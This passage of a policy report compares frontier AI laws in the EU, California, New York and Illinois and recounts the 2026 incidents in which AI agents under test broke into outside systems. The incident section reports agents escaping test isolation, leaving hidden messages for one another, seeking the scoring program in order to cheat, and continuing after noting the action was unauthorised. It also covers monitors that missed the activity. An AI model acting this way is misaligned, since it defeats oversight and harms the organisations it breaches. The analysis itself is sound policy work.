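These duties are compulsory but general. Article 55 doesn't specify how much help with a pathogen is too much, or how good a safeguard has to be. A developer must either follow the code of practice, which fills in the detail, or show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### How the code of practice works

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties. Yoshua Bengio led part of the work on its Safety and Security chapter. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and by August Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed it. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act,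 but it still has to obey article 55.

A signatory starts by dividing each systemic risk into tiers, the code's equivalent of capability thresholds. It must define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For biological weapons, a low tier might cover models that explain published methods, and a higher tier those that guide a novice through the difficult laboratory steps. The signatory then describes the safeguards for each tier and allows a margin for error in its tests.

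If the company finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it must take appropriate measures, such as not releasing the model or withdrawing it. This resembles the promise that developers made at Seoul, but the Commission can now ask whether the company kept it. The company still writes the criteria for acceptable risk, which is the weak point.

The company must also give the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report explains how the company identified and tested for each risk, which safeguards it chose and why it decided to release the model. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim one. The public could then be using the model before officials have read the complete argument for its safety.

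Signatories must bring in independent outside evaluators as well as doing their own tests. They can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early enough and could not find anyone qualified. The code suggests a public call lasting 20 working days as evidence of a real search. This second exception is understandable when so few people can do the work, but it gives companies less reason to help outside testers become qualified.

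The code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first incident report. A company has two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

### What the Commission can do

For the first year the Commission could not fine a developer that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict the sale of a model or have the model withdrawn or recalled. If a developer breaks the rules or refuses such a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

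Officials have sent their first requests for information. The Commission also reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, the model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. As in Britain, officials rely on the developer's consent, but the Commission can use its legal powers if cooperation fails. The agreement was still useful because the Act's duties depend largely on a model being on the EU market, and a developer could dispute whether a model offered only to a few partners meets that condition.

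The EU's system is the strictest of the four because the EU can remove a model. But it can do so only after release, and removal does little about weights that people have already downloaded.

### California: publish a policy and keep to it

In 2024 California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of experts for a new approach, and their report led to SB 53. In its analysis, a State Assembly committee called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

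The text in AGORA defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, which has to cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds and safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, and the dangers of models used internally.

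SB 53 also requires the company to comply with its framework. This is the main advance on the White House and Seoul pledges, because breaking a published promise now carries a penalty. But the company may change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. This rule permits changes like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general promise to pause.

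A large developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

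All frontier developers, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
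- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke this

Only the last kind can occur without anyone being harmed. If a spy copied the weights of a company's most dangerous model, the theft would not be a reportable incident until somebody was hurt, and by then officials would have lost the chance to prepare.

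SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks, which gives officials another way to learn of problems. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter, though not with an executive whom the disclosure accuses of wrongdoing.

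Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from a large developer. Smaller developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them. The act does not let any state official set a threshold, demand a safeguard, delay a release or recall a model. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

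### New York: a shorter deadline and a regulator with rule-making power

New York's legislature also began with a stricter proposal. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reported that the 2025 version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that it had found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would still have judged the risk itself, but an honest judgement could have legally barred the release.

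Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature change it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, drops the prohibition and follows California's model. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalties also fell, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

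California and New York require frameworks that cover the same ten subjects, and Morrison Foerster describes them as identical. However, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California requires them to describe only how they approach it. A New York regulator could use the phrase "in detail" to reject a vague framework.

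New York's incident deadline is also much shorter than California's. A developer has 72 hours to report, and that period can start once it has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has happened. California allows 15 days from discovery. But New York copied California's definition of an incident, so officials would hear sooner about the same small set of events. New York's act has no separate section protecting whistleblowers.

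The more important difference may be that the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will also administer the act. The department can make rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York could tighten some requirements without another bill. The department's power to do this is less certain for some rules, since companies would probably challenge one that restored the prohibition the legislature removed.

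A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement has to give only the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. The developer must also pay its share of the state's costs of administering the act.

### Illinois: an annual independent audit

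SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, with sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill, said in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that the state had a responsibility to confront catastrophic risks from AI, even though AI had promise for medicine and science.

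Most of the Illinois act copies California's, but its 72-hour deadline and scale of penalties come from New York's. Its main addition is the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither of those acts required one, and describes Illinois as moving from self-reporting to outside verification.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a framework from 1 January 2028. Each developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on that date or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models.

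Auditors have a right to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may make them read it on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. These limits protect secrets from theft, but they could make it hard for an auditor to support a critical finding that the company disputes.

The auditor's report must do three main things:

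- state whether the company has substantially complied with the requirements on frameworks, disclosure and honest statements
- describe any material departure, with an explanation and recommendations
- assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out

Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. This goes further than the White House Accord, whose signatories did not promise to publish any of their auditors' findings. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, and the company may still redact the report if they ask to see it. But the act also exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" those officials from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected them to receive some. A court case might settle which passages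 officials can demand.

The Illinois act does not require auditors to judge whether a company's thresholds are sensible, so a company with a weak policy could pass its audit, as it could under the White House Accord. The act requires auditors to use generally accepted auditing standards, but standardised audits of AI safety do not yet exist. The first few auditors will have to invent much of the method, probably in discussion with the companies they are checking. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers arrange a trial audit before the duty begins. A trial would give both companies and auditors practice.

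California addressed who should do such work in September 2026, with two laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Both began as bills in 2025. AB 1405 originally proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept complaints of misconduct. SB 813 originally proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models receive some protection in injury lawsuits. Enrolment would help to fill a gap in Illinois, where a company judges its auditor's competence when it hires one. Certification is the more dangerous proposal for catastrophic risk, because developers would have reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers that wanted their business would have reason to be lenient.

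### One model under three laws

Suppose that in 2028 a developer with $5 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The company sells in Europe, California and Illinois, has signed the EU code, and uses the same framework everywhere. Under that framework, a model crosses the biological threshold if it lets novices complete certain laboratory steps as reliably as trained technicians. Before release, the company runs a trial and finds that its model does this.

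| What happens | European Union | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passes the legal limit | The company notifies the Commission within two weeks | No notice is due | The company already needs a disclosure statement on file |
| The trial shows that the model has crossed the threshold | The company chooses safeguards and records the result for its model report | The company follows its framework, and no incident report is due | The same as in California |
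| The company releases the model | The company decides and sends the AI Office its model report | The company decides and publishes a summary of its risk assessment | The same as in California, and an auditor later checks compliance |
| An attacker uses the model's expert help to poison 60 people, three of whom die | The company reports to the AI Office within 10 days | The company reports to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | The company reports to the emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours |

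None of the three places requires an official to agree before a company releases a model that the company itself has found dangerous. The company decides whether its filters are good enough to offset the danger it saw in the trial. If the company uses the model internally before release and assesses the danger, California and Illinois should receive a summary, normally within three months, but the company could release the model before then.

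The last row would look different if the attacker had killed three people and injured 20. Under the EU code, a single death is enough to require a report. In California and Illinois, the company could argue that it had nothing to report, because the harm fell short of the states' definition of a catastrophe and nobody had lost control of the model or stolen it. If the police had caught the attacker with instructions from the model and an unfinished weapon, neither state's reporting duty would clearly apply, even though officials would want this kind of warning.

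Suppose the framework promised a filter for questions about pathogens, and the company launched the model without switching the filter on. The Commission could fine the company and have the model withdrawn. California's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation, but would first have to learn that the filter was off, perhaps from an employee. In Illinois the auditor should discover this, though possibly not until months after launch. The attorney general there could then use the published report as a lead.

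### Cost, self-written standards and enforcement

Companies object that several overlapping laws are expensive to follow. Wiley's lawyers describe New York's act as another unique state standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues instead that a common model is emerging, because the three states' laws share their core definitions and structure. The second description fits the texts better. A company can write one framework for all three states and meet the shortest deadline in each. The system card that it already publishes with a new AI model can serve as the release report. The audit is an extra expense, but only for companies with revenue above $500 million.

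Each state can also accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict. Illinois will do so only if the federal rules also require equivalent audits. This would reduce duplication without lowering the standard. It is a better way to address the complaint about cost than removing the state duties before a federal replacement exists.

The complaint that companies write the standard they must meet is harder to answer. A developer can be penalized for omitting a specific safeguard it promised, but it is difficult to show that a developer broke a promise to take "appropriate measures". The laws therefore give cautious lawyers a reason to make frameworks vaguer. Publication limits this a little, because journalists and rivals can compare the texts. The EU code does more by requiring measurable tiers, and New York's regulator might do something similar through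 its rules.

Supporters of the American approach reply that legislators do not yet know enough to write the standard themselves. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to start with structured transparency and collect evidence for later regulation. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Starting with disclosure is sensible if the evidence arrives in time and legislators use it.

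Public information about incidents is arriving slowly so far. California's first annual summary is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Each summary will be anonymous and aggregated, and the underlying incident reports are exempt from public records requests. A year after California's SB 53 took effect, outsiders will still be judging compliance mainly from what companies choose to put in their documents.

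There is no sign that SB 53 quickly led many more companies to publish frameworks. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies for 2025, before the act applied, and GovAI researchers counted the same number in March 2026, though the two teams may have used different criteria. The act may have had little room to make a difference, since most companies large enough to fall under it had already published something. It could have a greater effect on whether those companies keep their promises, but counting documents can't measure that.

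Officials also need enough staff to read what companies send them. In Illinois, the emergency management agency will receive disclosure statements, incident reports, quarterly risk summaries and audits. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, warns that the agency must build new infrastructure to handle this highly technical material. The company stands to gain from such spending, but it is probably right about the workload. New York and Illinois can at least charge developers for the cost of running their acts, while SB 53 includes no such fee.

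Audits reduce officials' work by making companies pay outside auditors to do the detailed checking. But only the attorney general can seek the penalties, and must be able to recognise a serious failure in a redacted report. New York and Illinois also give private citizens no right to sue under these acts, so if the attorney general's office lacks the time or knowledge to bring a case, nobody else can enforce the company's promises under the state's frontier AI law.

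The small size of the fines makes this more serious. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and 0.02% for the developer in the example above, which has $5 billion in revenue. Delaying an important model by a few weeks could cost far more. The Commission can threaten the same developer with a fine of up to $150 million and the loss of the European market.

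## The AI agent incidents of 2026: what companies did and when governments learned

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. An agent is a model that carries out a long task on a computer by itself. Over the next few months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems.

Nobody died and the known damage was modest, so none of these incidents came close to a catastrophe as legislators define it. They are still a useful test of how well AI companies manage risk themselves, because the agents acted outside their developers' control during internal tests, where the developers were best placed to see it. Other people's safety depended on whether the company noticed the activity, stopped it and warned those affected.

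### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The models had fewer safeguards than its public products. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got online and found a way to leave one another messages. Of the tasks they discussed in those messages, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

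Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined these messages for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mostly looking for clues about the program that scored the test, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, so the attack did not raise their scores. Some agents continued even after noting in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, while others refused to take part.

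The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with this kind of test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

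The model most responsible for the attack was one that OpenAI had built for its own research and did not plan to release. Pre-release testing, the main check that the American and British institutes offer, might therefore never have covered it.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board. The employees on call decided the test could continue.

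On 4 July the agents' activity brought down a shared service inside the company. Security staff opened an incident the next day. They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed. The managers leading the response did not know how significant the messages between agents were, although colleagues had seen some of them more than a month earlier. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

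OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have caught the attack. They read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but the company admits that it did not run them on these tests of hacking ability. It estimates that the monitors it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident.

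OpenAI called the attack unprecedented, but Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, later called it "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Both descriptions are partly right. The agents used some previously unknown software flaws, so OpenAI could hardly have predicted their exact route. But its staff had already seen agents getting online and communicating without permission, and even a non-expert could have seen that this was a reason to stop and investigate.

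### When victims, governments and the public found out

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It told the police and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its agents were responsible. Its agents had also broken into an Australian government portal in June, and the victim did not notice.

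| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal, Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the break-in | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 19 June 2026, Australian time |
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face found the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents | OpenAI, in a review of old training and test runs |
| When OpenAI knew | 20 July | By 12 August |
| When OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
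| When the public learned | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Late September, from the prime minister |
| What followed | A pause in some training, outside investigators and lawsuits | An apology, a parliamentary hearing and plans for a law |

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the first break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI claims to have found out only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's published account is that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that its staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. The Record's reporting fits OpenAI's account better, because Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were, although Hugging Face's public notice may have helped OpenAI make the connection. Either way, OpenAI did not know what its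 agents had done to another company until a week after the attack.

OpenAI took much longer to report the Australian case. It had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events from emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company waited another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The notice came 83 days after the break-in, while California allows 15 days to report the incidents its law covers.

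OpenAI emailed the news to an address where the public can report security flaws. Agency staff did not notice the email until the following afternoon and did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived. The government therefore caused part of the delay. A legal deadline would have brought the warning sooner, but the government would also have needed staff ready to receive it.

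Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but had learned that it was better to share partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. The email is the best evidence of OpenAI's good faith, since the company could probably have kept quiet. Kwon's answer also means that the Australian government had no independent way of knowing what had happened to its own website.

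Other companies disclosed incidents after OpenAI did. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during tests that had been running with faulty settings since as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. Some of those affected may have waited about three months for a public explanation. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said that one of its models had also hacked a real system during testing. The order of events suggests that OpenAI's admission led its rivals to check their own records, or at least made it easier for them to disclose incidents.

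Slow detection did not cause every delay. OpenAI agents had also written to several outside websites, which the company called the "wiki incident", and the public learned of it from an outside report. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a subject for research papers. According to SiliconANGLE, the company had classed the behaviour as a research matter rather than a security one. When a developer classifies its own incidents, outsiders can therefore remain uninformed even if nobody decides to hide anything.

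On 16 September OpenAI published rules for disclosing such incidents and promised to favour openness even when unsure how much an incident mattered. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies had often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found the problem.

OpenAI's public disclosures still had gaps two months after it made its promise. California alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 cases public by mid-November. IBTimes UK cautions that the larger number does not mean 80 successful attacks. Many of the unpublished cases may have been trivial, and OpenAI maintains that it has found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Without a description of the cases, nobody outside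 the company and the attorney general's office can check how serious they were.

### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI took expensive steps that no law required. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, moved staff to safety and security work, and locked away the model behind the attack. From then on, it required monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model used tools in training or testing. OpenAI described the cost and the delay to its research as significant, without giving a figure.

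By early October the company was also spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for past incidents, and it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search went back to November 2025. A company that cared only about its reputation would have had little reason to look so hard for more bad news, although OpenAI also had to expect investigators to find some of it.

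OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, two days after publishing its account of the attack, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September another agent got out of its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for two more hours before staff intervened.

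In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. If California's account is correct, either employees did not follow the new rule or the company had not classed the alert as severe. Either would be worrying so soon after the July attack. Still, OpenAI reported the escape within days, far faster than it had told Australia about the Medicare incident.

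By 25 September the company had announced a second, broader pause, covering other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Three days later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is the clearest case in 2026 of OpenAI giving up a product because of its own safety tests, and competitors were still releasing models at the time. Anthropic's six-week delay followed in November.

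These decisions are evidence that companies will sometimes put safety before revenue. But OpenAI did not pause training after the warnings of May and June, which only its own staff knew about. It first did so after the attack on Hugging Face had become public. The earlier signs were less serious, so the comparison is imperfect, but publicity may have mattered as much as the danger did. If so, companies manage risk better when outsiders are likely to find out about failures, and much less well when they use a model only internally.

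When the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI over the hack, the company cited its voluntary steps in its defence. It said it had published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). Companies may be more willing to pause if they expect judges to count it in their favour.

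### The investigators OpenAI invited

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser and let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, study how the agents had behaved. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand complete records of individual agents' work. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of records after they pointed out gaps.

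OpenAI limited the researchers' inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week of that period. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only that week as the scope.) They could not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation or its planned repairs. Their report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did, but it reveals much less about why employees missed the warnings. The reasons employees missed them matter more for judging how well a company manages its own risks, and the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI to explain them.

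OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, and it limited how many passages of the agents' reasoning Wijk and colleagues could quote word for word. They accepted no fee, only free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, and stated that the report discloses anything else OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

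METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A public body with legal powers could demand this access without worrying about whether the company would invite it back, though it would need people as skilled as METR's to use the access well.

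### Inquiries and lawsuits

American officials began investigating soon after OpenAI's disclosure. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in late August. In September, members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

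The FTC opened an inquiry into the whole AI industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) describes the inquiry as a response to the Hugging Face attack, although Axios reported in September that it had begun before OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. Myrow notes that such investigations can take years, and that by then developers will have replaced the models concerned several times.

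In Europe, the AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagreed over whether the AI Act covered the incidents. One difficulty was that the Hugging Face incident was caused mainly by a research model that OpenAI had never meant to put on the market.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for the most drastic remedy. He had sued OpenAI on 1 June over harm to children and acts of violence. On 28 September he asked the court for a temporary order that would, among other things, stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. Much of the request concerned minors and how ChatGPT presents itself (WPTV, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, 2026). If a judge granted the part on new models, it would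 resemble licensing, but without a statute to define adequate safeguards or a specialist agency to assess them.

The Australian hearing produced an apology and a policy concession. Altman declined to attend, but Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of incidents. Ministers announced plans for a frontier AI law the following month.

On 16 November, California filed the first state lawsuit specifically about the cyberattacks. Bonta accused OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models, of creating a public nuisance, and of obstructing his investigation. OpenAI denies obstructing it. A company spokesman told NPR that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had found (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws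 but not SB 53, perhaps because the act defines an incident so narrowly.

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the company was spending each day to search its records. A court could count violations differently and reach a much higher total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged conduct and change how it develops and tests models, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

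By early December 2026 no public authority appeared to have fined a developer over the break-ins. Hugging Face, the most obvious victim, had chosen not to sue, as ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026) reports. The California case may be most useful for the evidence it produces. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the state's right to demand documents could produce a fuller account of what happened, including the internal decisions that METR could not examine. If OpenAI settles before trial, much of that evidence may stay private.

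## Safety delegated to industry in nuclear power, chemicals and aviation

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but outsiders had no way of knowing. Governments have left safety work to other dangerous industries for decades, with mixed results. In the United States, companies that run nuclear reactors inspect one another's plants, which has gone well on the whole. Chemical manufacturers adopted a common safety programme, but it did little about pollution in its first decade. Aircraft makers' own employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft, and this arrangement failed to prevent two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX that killed 346 people.

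### Nuclear power: inspection by other operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening. A presidential commission investigated and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that they fund and that has no legal powers.

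INPO inspects each plant about every two years with a team of its own staff and experienced people on loan from other plants. The team spends around two weeks watching operators, checking equipment and interviewing employees. It then briefs the company's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the reports, which makes it easier for employees to admit mistakes and for inspectors to write bluntly.

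A bad grade is embarrassing because INPO reviews the results with the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting. It is also expensive because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Devanney, a commentator hostile to federal nuclear regulation, writes that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

Nuclear executives have good reason to care about the safety of one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident does more damage than the owner's insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country must help pay. After Three Mile Island, another meltdown could also have turned the public against all of them. Joseph Rees named his 1994 study of the industry after that accident *Hostages of Each Other* because of this shared danger, and he judged self-regulation a surprising success.

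INPO's influence also depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The plant was now earning nothing, which gave the owner's directors a much stronger reason to listen to INPO. INPO sent them a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left.

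US reactors became much more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times because something had gone wrong, but by the early 2000s many went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. Over the same period, the fleet's output rose from under 60% of capacity to about 90%. No US commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

INPO accounts for only part of the improvement, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience. Owners had a financial reason to improve as well, since better-run plants make more money. Wolak and Taylor, who compared risk regulation in nuclear power and finance, still think nuclear power managed risk better partly because of INPO's thorough monitoring and strong incentives.

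James Ellis, a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), says that it works only on nuclear safety and is independent of its members and the regulator. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the presidential commission considered recommending a safety body for the oil industry modelled on INPO. The commission's co-chairman said this body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). The industry did create a safety centre, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying group.

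Peer inspection did not catch everything. In 1996 all three reactors at Millstone in Connecticut were on the NRC's list of plants needing extra attention, and the agency was receiving about 50 allegations a year from people there. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, which both INPO and the NRC had missed. A successful peer inspector can also give a regulator an excuse to do less. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

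### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association responded at the end of the decade with Responsible Care, a programme to reduce accidents and pollution and regain the public's trust. Members had to adopt its codes of practice, but during the 1990s the programme did not require outside checks on whether they followed them. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

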